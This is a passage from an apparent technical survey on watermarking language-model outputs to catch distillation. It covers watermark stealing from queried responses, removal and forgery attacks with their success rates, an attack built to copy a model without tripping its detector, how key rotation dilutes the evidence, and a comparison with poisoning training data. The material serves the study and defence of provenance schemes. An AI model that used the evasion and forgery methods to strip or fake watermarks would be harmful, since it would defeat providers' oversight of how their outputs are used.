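A distiller can also study the watermark before training. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, assumed an attacker who knows the scheme but not the key. The attacker collects the teacher's responses, measures how often each token follows a given group of words, and compares that with ordinary text. A token that follows those words much more often in the teacher's responses is probably green in that context.

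An attacker can steal a watermark's rules by querying the model, which costs less than $50 at January 2024 prices. The attacker can then remove the watermark from other text or forge it, and both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. Against one of the most robust schemes, an ordinary paraphraser removed the watermark from almost no long texts, but from over 80% of them when it used the stolen rules.

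In later work, *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that selects among several estimates of the watermark's rules as it generates each token, whereas earlier attacks followed a fixed strategy. *δ-STEAL* (2025) is designed to copy a model without triggering its watermark detector.

An outsider may also be able to check whether a model has a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) examines a test in which the tester writes a sentence and asks the model to choose a word from a list after it. If the choice shifts with the preceding words as it would under a green list, the model may be watermarked. The test works only when the model gives the words similar probabilities, and some ordinary preferences look exactly like a watermark.

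If the green list depended on more of the preceding tokens, an attacker would need examples of many more combinations to work out the rules, but the student would also need them to learn the watermark. Pan and colleagues scored a million tokens from each student and found a p-value of about 10⁻²³ when the list depended on two previous tokens, but 0.14 when it depended on three. SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses in Gemini, was undetectable in students even when it depended on two. A watermark that identifies text well may therefore fail to show which students were trained on it.

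Forgery also weakens the evidence. Someone who knows the watermark's rules could publish text that carries the provider's watermark, and an innocent developer might collect it from the web. Honest customers publish watermarked responses too. A positive test therefore shows that the student trained on watermarked text, but not that its developer queried the teacher or broke the terms of service. The provider would still need evidence from account records.

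### The cost of changing watermark keys

Changing the key limits both theft and forgery, because rules learned under one key don't apply to text made with the next. But a student trained on text from several keys has fewer examples of each pattern, and the patterns can conflict, since a word that is green after "the" under one key may be red under another.

The closest evidence comes from students trained on two teachers. Pan and colleagues trained a student on 100,000 responses from each of two sources whose green lists were exact opposites. The two detectors gave p-values of 0.28 and 0.72, compared with about 10⁻²⁸ for a single source, so the watermarks had cancelled each other out. Random keys conflict less, but detection still became harder with more sources, while the student's conversation scores stayed about the same. These experiments represent a distiller who copies several providers,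 but a single provider that changes its key would create the same kind of mixture.

By a rough calculation, the evidence weakens quickly as the number of keys grows. Suppose one key gives the student a surplus of two percentage points, so that 27% of its tokens are green instead of 25%. Testing 10,000 tokens then gives z = 4.6. If v keys contribute equally to the training data and the surplus under each falls in proportion, the provider needs v² times as many tokens to reach the same z for a single key. If it adds up the green counts under all the keys, it needs only v times as many.

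| Keys in the training data | Surplus per key | Tokens needed, one key at a time | Tokens needed, all keys together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.2 points | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 50 | 0.04 points | 25 million | 500,000 |

The provider may not know which keys were in use when the distiller collected its data. If it tries 1,000 keys, each key's p-value must be 1,000 times smaller to keep the same overall risk of a false alarm. Tightening the threshold from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million takes only about 1.7 times as many tokens, so dilution increases the number of tokens needed far more than trying extra keys does.

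A separate key for each customer would be the worst choice against a distiller with thousands of accounts, since each account contributes almost nothing to the student. Separate keys could still show which account a published text came from. A provider that wants to detect distillation would do better to use one key for months at a time. It also has to keep old keys secret indefinitely, because anyone who obtains one can remove or forge the watermark in text from the period when that key was in use.

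### Watermarks and poison side by side

The table compares green-list watermarks with poison that a distiller can clean. The entries for rotated poison are mostly predictions.

| | Static watermark | Rotated watermark | Static poison | Rotated poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prove copying | Prove copying and limit forgery | Weaken the student | Weaken the student and delay cleaning |
| Cost to users | Small if weak, large if strong | The same | Often a large loss of accuracy | The same, with more versions to test |
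| What a leak destroys | Trust in all text marked with the key | Trust in text from one period | Protection of all text the distiller can now repair | Protection of one version, if the others are unrelated |
| What cleaning destroys | The evidence | Evidence that dilution has already weakened | The harm to the student | The harm, often in every version at once |
| Is one surviving trace enough? | No, but a small share can be | No, and each key needs its own share | No, most must survive | No, most must survive |

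A leaked watermark key lets a distiller remove the watermark from text it has stored, just as a leaked poisoning method may let it repair poisoned text. But the key also lets others forge the watermark, so the provider can no longer rely on a positive test, even against a distiller who did no cleaning. Poisoning doesn't have this problem because its effect doesn't depend on anyone believing the provider.

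The last row shows the main advantage of a watermark. Suppose a distiller has 100,000 responses and completely cleans 90% of them. The remaining 10,000 could still identify the student, since Sander and colleagues detected the watermark from the student's text alone when 10% of the responses were watermarked. Poison left in 10% of the responses would probably do very little, judging by the tests of style steering.
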